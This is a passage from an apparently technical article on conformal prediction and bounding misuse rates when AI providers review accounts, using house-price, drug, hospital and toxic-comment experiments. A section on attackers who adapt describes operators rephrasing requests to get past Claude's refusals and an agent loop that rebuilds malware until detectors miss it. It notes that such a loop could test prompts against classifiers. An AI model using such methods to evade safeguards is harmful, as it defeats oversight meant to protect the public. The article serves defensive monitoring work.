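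Another version calculates both settings once, and its guarantee holds with a chosen probability over the draw of the calibration set. It suits systems that select a large share of cases. In the running example, only 0.2% of accounts are selected. When the method estimates this share from 20,000 accounts, its safety margin is almost one percentage point at 90% confidence, so the lower bound on the share is zero and the guarantee does not apply. A bound above zero would require more than 460,000 calibration accounts.

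Xu, Guo and Wei tested both versions on retinal images that clinicians had graded from 0 to 4 for diabetic eye disease. The second version had an average loss of about 0.093 among selected images, below the limit of 0.1. The method gives no guarantee for cases it does not select. Xu, Guo and Wei would leave those to human reviewers or a more specialised model.

It also cannot control the misuse rate by adjusting the selection threshold alone, because lowering the threshold can either raise or lower the rate. In the running example, the expected share of harmless accounts is 20% at a threshold of 1.0, 40% at 0.7 and 35% at 0.6. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) warns that the original form of conformal risk control can fail arbitrarily badly for losses like this, and derives guarantees for a wider class of procedures.

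Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, treat the loss among selected cases as the ratio of the expected loss from selected cases to the share selected. Their procedure tries a fixed list of thresholds, keeps those whose upper bound on this ratio is low enough, and reports failure if none qualify. The provider can choose among the remaining thresholds after seeing the results.

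Selecting only a small share of accounts still widens the margin, but less than under a simpler bound. The margin grows with one over the square root of the minimum share selected, instead of one over the share itself. At a minimum share of 0.2%, these factors are about 22 and 500.

### Misuse outside the list

None of these bounds covers harmful accounts that never reach review. In the running example, the misuse rate is about 65% among reviewed accounts and 0.2% among all accounts. Reviewers find about 130 of the 200 harmful accounts and miss the other 70, or 35%.

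A provider can raise the misuse rate among reviewed accounts by reviewing fewer accounts. If it reviewed only the 50 accounts with a score of 1.0, the rate would rise to 80%, but reviewers would find only about 40 harmful accounts and miss 160.

Estimating missed misuse requires labels for accounts that look ordinary. The calibration set has 19,960 accounts below the cutoff, 14 of them harmful. Scaling this up to the 99,800 unreviewed accounts gives an estimate of 70 missed cases, with a 95% interval of roughly 38 to 117. The provider needs to label the full calibration set to calculate this, whereas labelling only the 40 accounts above the cutoff is enough to estimate the misuse rate on the list.

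## What experiments on benchmark and moderation data show

The statisticians who developed selection-aware prediction sets tested them mainly on house prices, drug candidates and hospital patients. In most of those tests, ordinary prediction sets were wrong too often for the selected cases, while selection-aware sets came close to their target. But the statisticians split the data at random, so exchangeability always held. Two studies of toxic comments are closer to misuse review, but they raise a different problem because reviewers often disagree about the right label.

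### House prices

Bao and colleagues used a public dataset of 4,251 house prices. In each of 500 repetitions, they drew 1,500 houses at random and split them equally into training, calibration and test sets. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, estimated the prices. A selection rule then picked test houses with high estimates, and each picked house got a prediction interval with 90% nominal coverage. The table gives the coverage among the picked houses and the average width of their intervals, in millions.

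| Houses selected | Ordinary intervals | Cutoff from selected calibration houses | Benjamini–Yekutieli adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 30% of estimates | 75.20%, width 0.67 | 91.09%, width 1.23 | 92.44%, width 1.31 |
| Conformal selection of prices above 0.6 million, FDR limit 20% | 66.42%, width 0.67 | 91.98%, width 1.58 | 95.13%, width 3.13 |
| Upper of two clusters of estimates | 61.51%, width 0.67 | 91.43%, width 1.69 | 93.59%, width 1.87 |

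The often-quoted gap between 61.51% and 91.43% comes from the clustering rule, which was the worst of the three for ordinary intervals. Even under the mildest rule, a quarter of the ordinary intervals did not contain the true price.

Ordinary intervals share one cutoff, so they have the same width for every house. The corrected intervals had to be 1.8 to 2.5 times as wide, presumably because the model makes larger errors on expensive houses. The Benjamini–Yekutieli adjustment also met the target, but under conformal selection its intervals were twice as wide as the corrected ones.

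A price interval can widen a little at a time, but a prediction set for a harm label can only grow from one label to both. A misuse team could therefore lose much more information from the same correction than a house buyer would.

The size of the gap also depends on how selective the rule is. In one of Bao and colleagues' simulations, with 100 calibration cases and a 10% error level, ordinary intervals missed 8.9% of the true values when the rule picked 60 of 100 cases and 14.5% when it picked 60 of 200. The provider in the running example is far more selective, picking one account in 500.

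### Drug candidates

The outcome most like a harm label, yes-or-no and rarely "yes", comes from Jin and Ren's experiment on 41,127 compounds screened for activity against HIV. They trained a small neural network on 20% of the compounds and split the rest at random into calibration and test sets of about 16,450 each. They repeated this with ten trained networks and 100 splits per network, for 1,000 runs. The lists ranged from 20 to 15,000 compounds, and the shortest was more selective than the provider's list of 200 accounts out of 100,000.

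Whether ordinary sets were wrong too often depended on the nonconformity score. With the score from the running example, ordinary sets missed the true label more often than the target allowed among the compounds with the highest predicted activity, and less often among those with the lowest. The pattern reversed with another common score, APS ("adaptive prediction sets").

The basic form of APS scores a label by ranking all labels from most to least likely and adding up their probabilities, up to and including that label's own. "Inactive" therefore scores 0.99 for a compound with a 1% predicted chance of being active, but only 0.60 for one with a 40% chance. Because the likeliest label has the highest nonconformity score where predictions are most confident, a low cutoff excludes it for those compounds first. In the experiment at an error level of 80%, the compounds with the lowest predicted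 activity all got empty sets. Marginal coverage still held because the sets for other compounds contained the true label often enough.

A provider can't safely skip the correction by using APS, even though misuse review focuses on the top of the list. When Jin and Ren chose compounds by conformal selection instead of a fixed list length, ordinary sets exceeded a 10% target error rate with both scores. JOMI met its target in every case. With APS, its non-randomised version had higher coverage than necessary because a yes-or-no label allows so few different sets, and its randomised version removed the excess.

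Even a very strict error level may not help. If 3% of all compounds get the set {active}, a third of those sets can be wrong while the error rate over all compounds is only 1%. This would explain the drug-discovery data that Jin and Ren cite, where over 30% of such sets were wrong at the 1% level.

### Budgets and hospital stays

Jin and Ren also tested selection under a budget on the HIV data. They gave each compound an invented development cost and picked the compounds with the highest predicted activity until the money ran out. With 2,500 calibration and 2,500 test compounds, ordinary sets again had coverage that was too high with one score and too low with the other, while JOMI's coverage was close to exact. Reference sets tended to be larger when more compounds were picked.

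A knapsack experiment used DAVIS, a dataset of how strongly drugs bind to target proteins. An approximate solver chose drug–target pairs to maximize total predicted benefit within a budget. Over 1,000 runs, ordinary intervals missed the true binding strength much more often than they should have. JOMI's intervals were wider and met the target coverage rate.

Bao and colleagues found the opposite on DAVIS. Ordinary intervals for the pairs with high predicted binding were too wide and covered the true value more often than necessary, while the corrected intervals were narrower. The two teams used different selection rules and trained their models on different shares of the data, about 84% for Bao and colleagues and 20% for Jin and Ren. A provider therefore cannot assume that a result on one list will hold for another, even if both lists come from the same accounts.

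Jin and Ren's hospital data came from MIMIC-IV, a database of patient records. The task was to predict how many days a patient would stay in intensive care, with 3,000 calibration patients, 2,000 test patients and 500 runs. They tried three ways of selecting patients:

- A knapsack solver picked patients by predicted stay within a cost budget. Ordinary intervals were wrong too often.
- The rule picked patients whose ordinary interval was at most five days wide. These intervals looked the most certain, and they too could fall short of their target.
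- The rule picked patients whose interval ended below six days. At strict error levels, ordinary intervals again missed too often.

JOMI met its target under all three rules. The last two resemble escalating accounts because their prediction set is {1}.

### Rules that depend on the order of cases

Sale and Ramdas simulated a million short histories to test methods for cases that arrive one at a time. Each history had ten labelled cases from before monitoring began and 20 that arrived later. Calibrating on all past cases, calibrating on every past case that the current rule would select, and the original version of CAP all exceeded the 40% error limit. EXPRESS and calibrating only on the ten earlier cases stayed within it.

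EXPRESS produced the narrowest typical intervals, but about 17.7% of its intervals were infinite because it found too few comparable cases. For a harm label, an infinite interval corresponds to {0,1}. Infinite intervals would probably be more common at the lower error levels a review team would want, because a finite interval requires nine comparable cases at a 10% error level but only two at 40%.

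In a longer simulation with 50 earlier cases and 200 arrivals, EXPRESS produced a growing share of infinite intervals. EXPRESS-M, which also uses the separate earlier sample, avoided most of them. CAP's false coverage rate exceeded 40%, while some other methods without a guarantee stayed below that level. Sale and Ramdas show that those methods fail under other conditions, so a good result on one benchmark may be luck.

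Zheng and Jin tested PEMI on 30,060 drug–target pairs from DAVIS, again at an error level of 40% and mostly with 10,000 runs per rule. Under a rule that raised its threshold as the number of selected pairs grew, the coverage of ordinary intervals stayed well below the target. EXPRESS's coverage stayed far above it, and after 180 of the 200 time points more than half of its intervals were infinite. PEMI's coverage stayed close to the target, and all its intervals were finite once about 40 labelled pairs had accumulated.

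The other rules resemble what a review team might do. One compared each prediction with a weighted average of recent predictions, and another with recent true outcomes. A third picked the pairs on which three models disagreed the most, much as a team might escalate accounts on which its classifiers disagree. Under all these rules, ordinary intervals fell short of the target coverage at most time points, while PEMI met it.

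OnlineSCI, the method that adjusts its cutoff after each error, did well or badly depending on its settings, and it can be hard to know in advance which settings will work.

Rare selection was the hardest case for PEMI. One rule limited false discoveries so strictly that very few pairs qualified, so Zheng and Jin relaxed its criteria and increased the number of runs to 100,000. PEMI's coverage was still valid, but many of its intervals were infinite, and the share of infinite intervals fell only slowly as data accumulated.

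### What random splitting cannot test

A random split makes the calibration and test cases exchangeable. If the selection rule also meets the required condition, the theorems guarantee the coverage of JOMI and PEMI. Good coverage in these experiments therefore confirms that the software works, but it is little evidence that the conditions hold in practice. The experiments are more useful for showing how badly ordinary sets can fail and how much wider the corrected sets have to be.

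These datasets lack several features of misuse review. Attackers can change their behaviour to avoid selection, which compounds do not do. The drug–target pairs have no natural order in time, so their arrival order is artificial. The development costs are also invented. Jin and Ren generated them partly from the model's predictions, whereas reviewer hours may depend on things the classifier does not measure.

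The reported coverage is also an average over hundreds or thousands of splits of the same data. A provider normally has one calibration set at a time, and with 40 accounts in the reference set, true coverage can easily be five percentage points off target. If a provider uses the same set for a year and finds 85% coverage over 10,000 reviews, the method may be working as designed with a slightly unlucky calibration set, or the accounts may have changed.

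A more demanding test would split the data by date. The provider could draw many calibration samples from one month's accounts, build prediction sets for the next month's review lists and compare average coverage with the target. If coverage fell short on later lists but not on lists from the same month, a change in the accounts would be the likely cause. The house, drug and hospital experiments do not include this comparison.

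### A cheap classifier on 142,658 comments

Moderation data show how far a harm score can be from human judgement. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) audited a commercial classifier that returns probabilities instead of text and costs about $0.000025 per comment. The audit used 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, a public archive. Several people rated each comment, and the archive records the share who called it toxic.

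Most of the comments came from a sample that deliberately included many contested cases. Another 24,965 were drawn at random from natural traffic. When the classifier gave a comment in this random sample a 0.97 probability of being toxic, only 49% of raters on average agreed that it was. A team that selected those comments and averaged their scores would have expected almost twice as much toxicity as the raters found.

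Calibration error on natural traffic was 0.33. Yadav then applied isotonic regression, which replaces scores with observed frequencies without reversing their order. This reduced the error to 0.13, which is still substantial. The remaining error may arise because a correction fitted mostly to contested comments does not suit ordinary traffic.

The same classifier was also overconfident outside this archive, with a calibration error of 0.29 on 7,599 comments from a hate-speech dataset. Yadav also compared it with five open-weight guard models, whose calibration errors ranged from 0.12 to 0.43 on 435 of the Civil Comments. Depending on the model, the guard models scored a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one 57% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yadav notes that guard models are meant to flag clear violations, not to rank borderline comments.

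Such poor ranking would make prediction sets less informative. If toxic and non-toxic comments have similar scores, no cutoff can exclude the wrong label for many comments without also excluding the right label for others.

Recalibration can also change which cases get reviewed. A team that reviews the highest scores would select largely the same cases, apart from new ties. But some teams review the cases near 0.5, where the classifier seems least certain. For the audited classifier, a raw score of 0.5 corresponded to a recalibrated probability of 0.24, so this rule would pick different comments before and after recalibration. A provider that recalibrates its scores therefore has to select from the calibration accounts using recalibrated scores as well.

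Yadav found that the raw version of this rule worked quite well when missing a toxic comment counted as five times as bad as removing a harmless one. At that ratio, it is best to remove a comment once its probability of being toxic exceeds 1/6, or about 0.17, which is close to 0.24. Reviewing the comments with recalibrated probabilities near 0.5 was slightly worse than picking comments at random. The raw rule therefore succeeded partly by coincidence, and Yadav recommends using recalibrated probabilities and the severity of each mistake directly.

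### Conformal sets for toxic comments

An earlier study, *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz, 2024), applied conformal prediction to comments from the same archive. It trained a small language model and used the raters' majority vote as the label. At a 10% error level, the prediction sets covered 89.7% to 90.1% of the labels, depending on the model and the conformal method.

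The system sent a comment to a human moderator if the comment's prediction set contained both labels. The classifier alone would have mislabeled between 35% and 42% of those comments. The sets therefore directed moderators to many errors, although the classifier was right in most cases.

Choosing comments for review because their prediction sets contain both labels distributes errors differently from choosing those with high harm scores. A set with both labels is never wrong, so all the errors fall on comments that the software decides alone. If a third of comments went to moderators and overall coverage was 90%, the error rate among the other two thirds would be 10% divided by 2/3, or 15%. Villate-Castillo and colleagues report marginal coverage, which does not show this difference.

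Their choice of data also shows how easily a calibration set can become unrepresentative. To measure disagreement reliably, they kept only comments with at least ten raters, which raised the share of toxic comments from about 8% to 39%. A cutoff calibrated on these comments would have no coverage guarantee for the whole archive. Separate cutoffs for toxic and non-toxic comments might not fix this, since heavily rated comments may well be more contested in both classes.

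Neither Yadav nor Villate-Castillo and colleagues tested selection-conditional prediction sets. Bao and colleagues, Jin and Ren, Sale and Ramdas, and Zheng and Jin did test them, but not on misuse reports, jailbreak attempts or customer accounts. Support for using these methods in misuse review therefore comes from the theorems and from results in quite different fields.

### What coverage means when reviewers disagree

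The 49% figure in Yadav's audit could mean either that raters agreed on which comments were toxic, and about half were, or that they split about evenly on every comment. A better classifier could separate the toxic comments from the rest in the first case, but in the second there are no distinct groups to separate.

If one reviewer would ban an account and another would clear it, the account has no single harm label until the provider decides how to combine their verdicts. Coverage is then the chance that the prediction set contains that combined label.

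Suppose 60% of a provider's reviewers would call a certain account harmful, and its prediction set is {1}. The chance that the set is right depends on who decides:

| How the provider sets the label | Chance that {1} is right |
|---|---|
| One random reviewer | 60% |
| Majority of three random reviewers | 65% |
| Majority of eleven random reviewers | 75% |
| Majority of all reviewers | 100% |

When reviewers split 60–40 on an account and one of them, chosen at random, decides its label, a classifier that predicts a single label can be right at most 60% of the time. Across a large group of such accounts, prediction sets can reach 90% coverage only if at least three quarters of the sets contain both labels. More calibration data would not change this.

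Conformal prediction remains valid when reviewers disagree, because it allows the same account to have different labels by chance. But the labelling procedure has to be the same for calibration and monitored accounts. If panels of eleven label the calibration set and single reviewers label the weekly list, the labels are not exchangeable. For accounts like the one in the table, the set {1} would be right 75% of the time in the calibration data and 60% on the weekly list.

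Prediction sets built from the classifier that Yadav audited would be poor at identifying contested cases by giving them both labels, because the classifier's confidence was almost unrelated to disagreement among raters (a correlation of −0.04). It gave one sarcastic comment a score of 0.96, although only 30% of raters called it toxic. With the nonconformity score from the running example, any cutoff between 0.04 and 0.96 would give this comment the set {1}, against the majority's view.

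Yadav found a better signal of disagreement by asking the classifier about six kinds of toxicity, such as threats and insults, and measuring how uncertain its answers were. This measure ranked a highly contested comment above a less contested one 75% of the time, compared with 46% for the classifier's ordinary confidence. But it did little better than chance on the hate-speech data, so the questions apparently need to match what reviewers disagree about. The extra questions were unnecessary for specialist models trained on Civil Comments, because their confidence already reflected disagreement fairly well.

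Villate-Castillo and colleagues instead trained their model to predict both toxicity and disagreement, and built a conformal interval for the disagreement. Moderators could then choose how much expected disagreement should trigger a review. A misuse team could similarly use predicted disagreement to sort accounts into "clear" and "contested" categories, each with its own cutoff, if enough labelled accounts in each category also passed the selection rule.

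Disagreement among reviewers can also move the misuse rate by more than the statistical margin of error. In the running example, 100 of the 200 reviewed accounts have a harm score of 0.7, and the other 100 are expected to include 80 harmful ones. Suppose 45% of reviewers would call each account with a score of 0.7 harmful, and everyone agrees about the rest. If one randomly chosen reviewer labels each account, we expect 45 + 80 = 125 harmful accounts, a misuse rate of 62.5%. If the majority of all reviewers decides, none of the accounts with a score of 0.7 count as harmful, and the rate is 40%. A larger calibration set would make either estimate more precise but could not show which definition of harmful is right.

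A provider can check for this problem with little extra work. About 20 of the 40 labelled accounts above the cutoff have a score of 0.7, and a second reviewer could review those accounts without seeing the first reviewer's verdicts. The two reviewers would agree on nearly all of them if the accounts were clear cases, but would disagree on about ten if 45% of reviewers would call each account harmful.

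## What deployed misuse monitoring reveals about the assumptions

Anthropic and OpenAI publicly describe how they look for misuse, and Anthropic also publishes counts of bans and appeals. These documents allow a rough check of the conditions behind the guarantees. Automated monitoring could probably meet the condition on the selection rule. Representative labels and exchangeable accounts are much harder to get, mainly because reviewers see only suspicious accounts and attackers keep changing tactics.

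### Could a provider rerun its selection?

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes several classifiers that run at once. Each is a Claude model prompted or fine-tuned to detect one kind of violation. Anthropic also uses software to summarise an account's interactions, and its investigators follow up leads.

JOMI reruns only the choice of accounts, not the scoring, so it doesn't require a language model to score the same text identically on every run, which the model may not do. If the software scores each account once, separately from the others, and the provider stores the result, the score is one of the account's features. The calibration accounts need scores from the same version of the classifier. A summary that draws on a single account can count as a feature in the same way.

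Classifier updates are harder to handle. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), explains that findings from each investigation of an influence operation go back into the detection systems. The classifier therefore depends on earlier labels, and perhaps on the order in which the cases came in. PEMI could handle this in theory, but the provider would have to retrain the classifier for every reordering. Freezing the classifier and drawing a calibration set that played no part in its training is far easier. The provider can then use both until the next update. After an update, the provider must rescore the calibration accounts. It can keep their labels if the new version did not learn from them, though some unlabelled calibration accounts may now score above the cutoff and need review.

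No such fix exists when human investigators choose the accounts. OpenAI's 2024 report under the same EU law describes investigators searching particular services for particular harms, such as scams. Other cases begin outside the company. Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and ended with a ban on a whole cluster of accounts. A provider cannot rerun such leads on calibration accounts, just as it cannot rerun the bank's tips.

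A provider could record how each account reached review and limit its guarantee to the accounts that software picked, but this would leave out some of the most serious cases.

### Why successful appeals do not measure wrong bans

A ban is the visible result of a review, so the share of bans that Anthropic later reverses might seem to give an error rate. Anthropic (2026) reports 1.45 million bans for July to December 2025, and Anthropic (2026) gives newer figures for the following half-year:

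| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Overturned bans | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Overturned bans per 100 appeals | 3.3 | 10.6 |
| Overturned bans per 100 bans | 0.12 | 0.37 |

Suppose all the appeals concerned bans from the same half-year and Anthropic decided every one correctly. We would then know from the 2025 figures that 1,700 of the 52,000 appealed bans were wrong and 50,300 were right. That would leave about 1.4 million bans that nobody appealed, so the error rate across all bans could be anywhere from 0.12%, if all of those were right, to 96.5%, if all were wrong.

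Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about who appeals. A business that loses access by mistake has a strong reason to appeal, while someone who barely used a free account may not bother. A scammer might appeal every ban, hoping for a lenient reviewer, or open another account instead. If one ban in ten were wrong and 1.2% of those wrong bans led to a successful appeal, Anthropic would have published the same figures.

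The share of appeals that succeeded tripled between the two half-years. This might mean that more bans were wrong, but a more lenient appeals team or a different mix of bans could also explain it. The mix matters because Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or its rules on supported regions, which need not involve harmful use.

A small random sample of bans would be more informative than all the appeals. If independent reviewers examined 400 randomly chosen bans and found 20 wrong, the estimated error rate would be 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 8%. The interval would be practically the same for one million bans as for eleven million. But an error rate for bans leaves out the accounts that reviewers cleared, so it is not the misuse rate among all reviewed accounts.

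### When only reviewed accounts have labels

The running example gives the provider a calibration set drawn by lottery. A real provider is more likely to have labels for accounts that its own selection rule chose for review. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) includes it in a mathematical model of a social media platform, where a post gets a label only if the software sends it to a human.

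Selective labels are harmless when the provider reviews every account above a fixed threshold and the accounts are much the same from week to week. If the threshold is 0.55, for example, last week's 200 reviewed accounts are a suitable category for the Mondrian method this week, and a better one than the 40 calibration accounts because the sample is larger. The provider could still use them if it raised the threshold, but if it lowered the threshold, it would have no labels for accounts between the new threshold and the old one.

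For example, the provider hires more staff and wants to know the misuse rate it would find on a list of 300. This list adds the 100 accounts with a score of 0.3, half of which are harmful, so the true rate is 180/300, or 60%. Past reviews covered only scores of 0.6 and above, except that a bank once reported ten accounts with a score of 0.3, and nine of them were harmful. The estimate depends on how the provider fills the gap:

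| Assumption about the 100 accounts with a score of 0.3 | Harmful accounts on the list | Estimated misuse rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed accounts are harmless | 130 | 43% |
| They resemble the accounts reviewed so far | 195 | 65% |
| They resemble the ten accounts the bank reported | 220 | 73% |

The reviewed accounts cannot show which assumption is closest to the truth, and more reviews of the same kind would only make the wrong estimates more precise.

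Labels can also be missing for the highest scores. According to Lykouris and Weng, platforms commonly use two thresholds. Software removes posts above the higher one and keeps posts below the lower one, and people review only those in between. Something similar may happen to accounts at AI companies. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in half a year come to about 63,000 a day, which is probably too many for staff to investigate individually. If the provider in the example automatically banned the 50 accounts with a score of 1.0 and counted them all as harmful, it would report a misuse rate of 70% for the top 200 accounts instead of 65%.

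### What random review repairs

A provider can fill the gap by letting a lottery decide some of the reviews and recording each account's chance of being picked. Suppose it reviews 180 of the 200 accounts with scores of 0.6 or more, so each has a 90% chance, and 20 of the 100 accounts with a score of 0.3, so each has a 20% chance. We expect 117 harmful accounts in the first group and 10 in the second. Dividing each number by the chance of review gives

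(117 / 0.9 + 10 / 0.2) / 300 = 60%,

which is the true rate for the list of 300. The estimate from a single week has a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points, nearly all of it from the 20 accounts with the low score. The lottery costs the provider three harmful accounts a week, since it finds 127 instead of 130.

Every account the estimate covers needs some chance of review, but when that chance is very small, the estimate can be far from the true number. Suppose the provider also wants to know how many of the 99,700 ordinary-looking accounts are harmful, and reviews ten of them at random each week. If 20 are harmful, the provider would find none of them in about nine years out of ten, and the estimate for those years would be zero. In a year when it found one, the estimate for an average week would be about 190. An unbiased method can produce both of these estimates, even though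 they are too far from 20 to be of much use.

Reweighting also requires the recorded selection probabilities to be correct. When an analyst chooses the accounts, those probabilities are unknown. A model could estimate them from account features, but weights based on those estimates would not correct for the bank's ten tips, because the bank knew something that the features do not show.

### Labels that arrive late

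In Lykouris and Weng's model, reviews also take time, and the delay depends on how many posts the software has sent to the queue. This can bias the labels a second time, because the reviews that finish first may not be typical.

Suppose reviewers have finished all 100 accounts with scores of 1.0 or 0.6, of which 80 are harmful, but only half of the 100 accounts with a score of 0.7. If the finished half is typical, 25 of its 50 accounts are harmful. The provider then sees 105 harmful accounts among 150, or 70%. Counting each finished account with a score of 0.7 twice gives 65%, the rate for all 200 accounts. But misuse may be quicker to confirm than to rule out. If the 50 finished accounts with a score of 0.7 are all harmful and the 50 still waiting are all harmless, the provider sees 130 harmful accounts among 150, or 87%, and weights based on the score cannot correct the error. Waiting until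 the whole batch has labels avoids both errors but makes the calibration set older.

A queue can also make the selection rule depend on order. Lykouris and Weng propose an algorithm that sends a post to review if the expected loss from leaving the decision to software outweighs the extra delay for other posts. It estimates that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. They prove that the algorithm does much better than software alone when posts stay online for a long time. To use PEMI with such a rule, a provider would have to simulate the queue for every reordering, including how long each review would have taken.

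Lykouris and Weng's algorithm for learning from reviews also sends some posts to humans because the labels would improve later decisions. It picks posts whose classification is still uncertain and does not randomize the choice, so the labels cannot be reweighted by known probabilities. Lykouris and Weng argue that setting aside reviewers to label a separate sample can waste the reviewers' time. This seems right for a platform that wants the best decisions, but a provider that wants to bound its misuse rate will have to accept some of that waste.

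### Drift

Labels go out of date even when they are perfectly accurate. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The company's risk-scoring system rated 33% of the actors as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second six months.

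If the accounts were split about evenly between the two periods, chance alone would typically produce a difference of only three or four percentage points. But Anthropic chose the 832 accounts from a larger set because it had enough detail to assess them thoroughly. Better records or different priorities among investigators could also have changed the mix. So the figures are good evidence that the accounts reaching investigators changed, but weaker evidence about attackers in general.

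Drift can change what a feature means as well as how common it is. Security teams have traditionally judged attackers partly by how many techniques they use. Anthropic found that this count is now a weak indicator of skill, since the least skilled actors in its data used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. One state-sponsored operation used 30, similar to the count for many medium-risk actors, yet Anthropic's system gave it the maximum risk score of 100. A classifier that learned to rely on the number of techniques would rank such accounts badly.

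In the running example, suppose the share of harmful accounts among those with a score of 0.7 falls from 50% to 30%. The misuse rate on the review list then drops from 65% to 55%. An old sample of 40 labelled accounts gives an interval of 47% to 80.5%, which still contains 55%, but an old sample of 350 gives about 60% to 70%, which is now too high. A large calibration set can be worse than a small one if it took so long to collect that the accounts changed.

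Labelling the full calibration set would take 100 weeks, much longer than the six months between Anthropic's two figures. Labelling only the 40 or so accounts above the cutoff would take a fifth of one week's reviews, so a provider could draw a new set often.

### Attackers who react to enforcement

Drift would happen even if attackers knew nothing about the monitoring. The monitoring causes adaptation when attackers learn what leads to a refusal or a ban and avoid it.

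Anthropic's September report describes operators adapting to refusals or detection. An operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to score staff articles partly by their politics. When Claude flagged this, the operator renamed the criteria in neutral terms and kept the scoring. After Claude refused to name real people as militants, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources. A Russian espionage group automated its evasion, using AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until they did not. Those agents were evading antivirus software, not Anthropic's classifiers, but a similar loop could presumably test prompts against a classifier.

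Suppose the people running the 40 harmful accounts with a score of 0.6 learn to make them look like ordinary accounts. The list of 200 then fills with 40 of the accounts that score 0.3, 20 of them harmful. The list has 110 harmful accounts instead of 130, a misuse rate of 55%, and 90 harmful accounts escape review instead of 70. A calibration set from before the change still gives an estimate of 65%.

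A bound based on past accounts is therefore weakest just after the provider starts enforcing a new rule. Drawing the calibration set at random from the current week's accounts avoids this problem, because attackers who have adapted are as likely to land in the calibration set as in the monitored group. Exchangeability then holds however attackers behave, provided they cannot tell which accounts are in the calibration set. This approach is close to a random audit of the review list itself. OnlineSCI's bound on the actual share of wrong sets also holds when attackers adapt.

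### Several accounts, one actor

Anthropic describes influence operators who rotated between accounts and hid behind VPNs, foreign phone numbers and third-party services. OpenAI's Russian case involved a cluster of accounts. Its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* reports two more operations in October 2026, one Russian and one Iranian, that used invented journalists and a think tank as cover.

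If a lottery splits one week's accounts into a calibration set and a monitored group, the accounts stay exchangeable even when some are linked. The interval for that week's list also stays valid, since it relies only on the lottery.

Shared control of accounts is a bigger problem for estimates of a long-run rate. Suppose the provider has 40 labelled accounts from earlier reviews, in eight groups of five. A different actor runs each group, so the accounts in a group are either all harmful or all harmless. The sample then contains eight independent cases instead of 40, and at a misuse rate of 65%, the standard error grows from 7.5 to about 17 percentage points. The provider may not notice, because these actors try to hide the links between their accounts.

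Links between accounts also affect selection. A provider might review every monitored account that shares a payment card with a calibration account known to be harmful. JOMI can rerun this rule, which does not depend on the order of the calibration set. But another calibration account would need a similar link to pass the swap test, and almost none would have one, so the prediction set at α = 0.1 would be {0,1}. The link may be excellent evidence of misuse, but there are too few comparable cases for conformal prediction to measure its strength.

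When credentials are stolen, an account's harm label can describe the behaviour of someone other than the customer. Anthropic reports that a French-speaking hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to Claude. The hacktivist's tool rotated between keys, so the malicious requests blended in with those of the keys' rightful owners. Full review of such an account would find misuse, so its harm label is 1 even though the customer is a victim. A provider that counts these accounts as harmful can have a high misuse rate among reviewed accounts and still ban many innocent customers.

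### Weighted conformal prediction

If the mix of accounts changes in a known way, a provider can keep its old calibration set and reweight it. Ryan Tibshirani, Rina Foygel Barber, Emmanuel Candès and Aaditya Ramdas introduced this method, called weighted conformal prediction, in 2019. It applies to covariate shift, where some kinds of account become more or less common but the chance of misuse for an account with given features stays the same.

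Each account with features x gets a weight w(x), which is how much more common such accounts are now than when the provider drew the calibration set. The cutoff is the smallest value v for which

sum of w(X_i) over calibration accounts with V_i ≤ v ≥ (1 − α) × [ sum of w(X_i) over all calibration accounts + w(X_new) ],

where X_new stands for the features of the new account. If no value is large enough, the cutoff is infinite. With equal weights this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

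The proof again starts from an unordered bag of the calibration accounts and the new one. Each account in the bag is equally likely to be the new one if there is no shift, but a shift makes that chance proportional to the account's weight. The weighted cutoff therefore puts the new account's true label in the prediction set with probability at least 1 − α.

Suppose the provider reviews every account above 0.55, and a new product triples the number of accounts with a score of 0.7. Half of these are still harmful, and nothing changes at the other scores. The review list grows to 400 accounts. At α = 0.35, the old calibration set gives an unweighted cutoff of 0.6, and coverage on the new list is 60%, below the target of 65%. If accounts with a score of 0.7 get a weight of 3 and the others get 1, the cutoff rises to 0.7 and coverage to 97.5%. (It overshoots because so many scores are tied.) The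 same weights correct the misuse rate. The 40 labelled accounts above the threshold give

(8 + 3 × 10 + 8) / (10 + 3 × 20 + 10) = 57.5%,

and 230 of the 400 accounts on the new list, which is also 57.5%, are indeed harmful.

Weighted conformal prediction can also correct for selective labels. If the provider knows each account's chance of review, it can weight the account by one divided by that chance.

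The provider usually has to estimate the weights. Lihua Lei and Candès proved in 2021 that the loss of coverage is at most half the average absolute error in the weights, if the true and estimated weights both average 1 over the calibration population. Ignoring the shift in the example could therefore reduce coverage by up to 25 percentage points, though the actual shortfall is only five.

Reweighting assumes that accounts with the same features keep the same chance of misuse, and adaptation breaks that assumption. When the 40 harmful accounts with a score of 0.6 learn to look ordinary, the number of harmful accounts among the ordinary-looking ones rises from 20 to 60. This triples the chance of misuse in that group but makes the group only 0.04% larger, so the weight on its accounts stays close to 1. A stolen key is an even harder case, because much of the account's activity comes from an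 honest customer. Reweighting also can't help with a new tactic that no calibration account used, because there are no examples to give more weight to.

### What providers publish about errors

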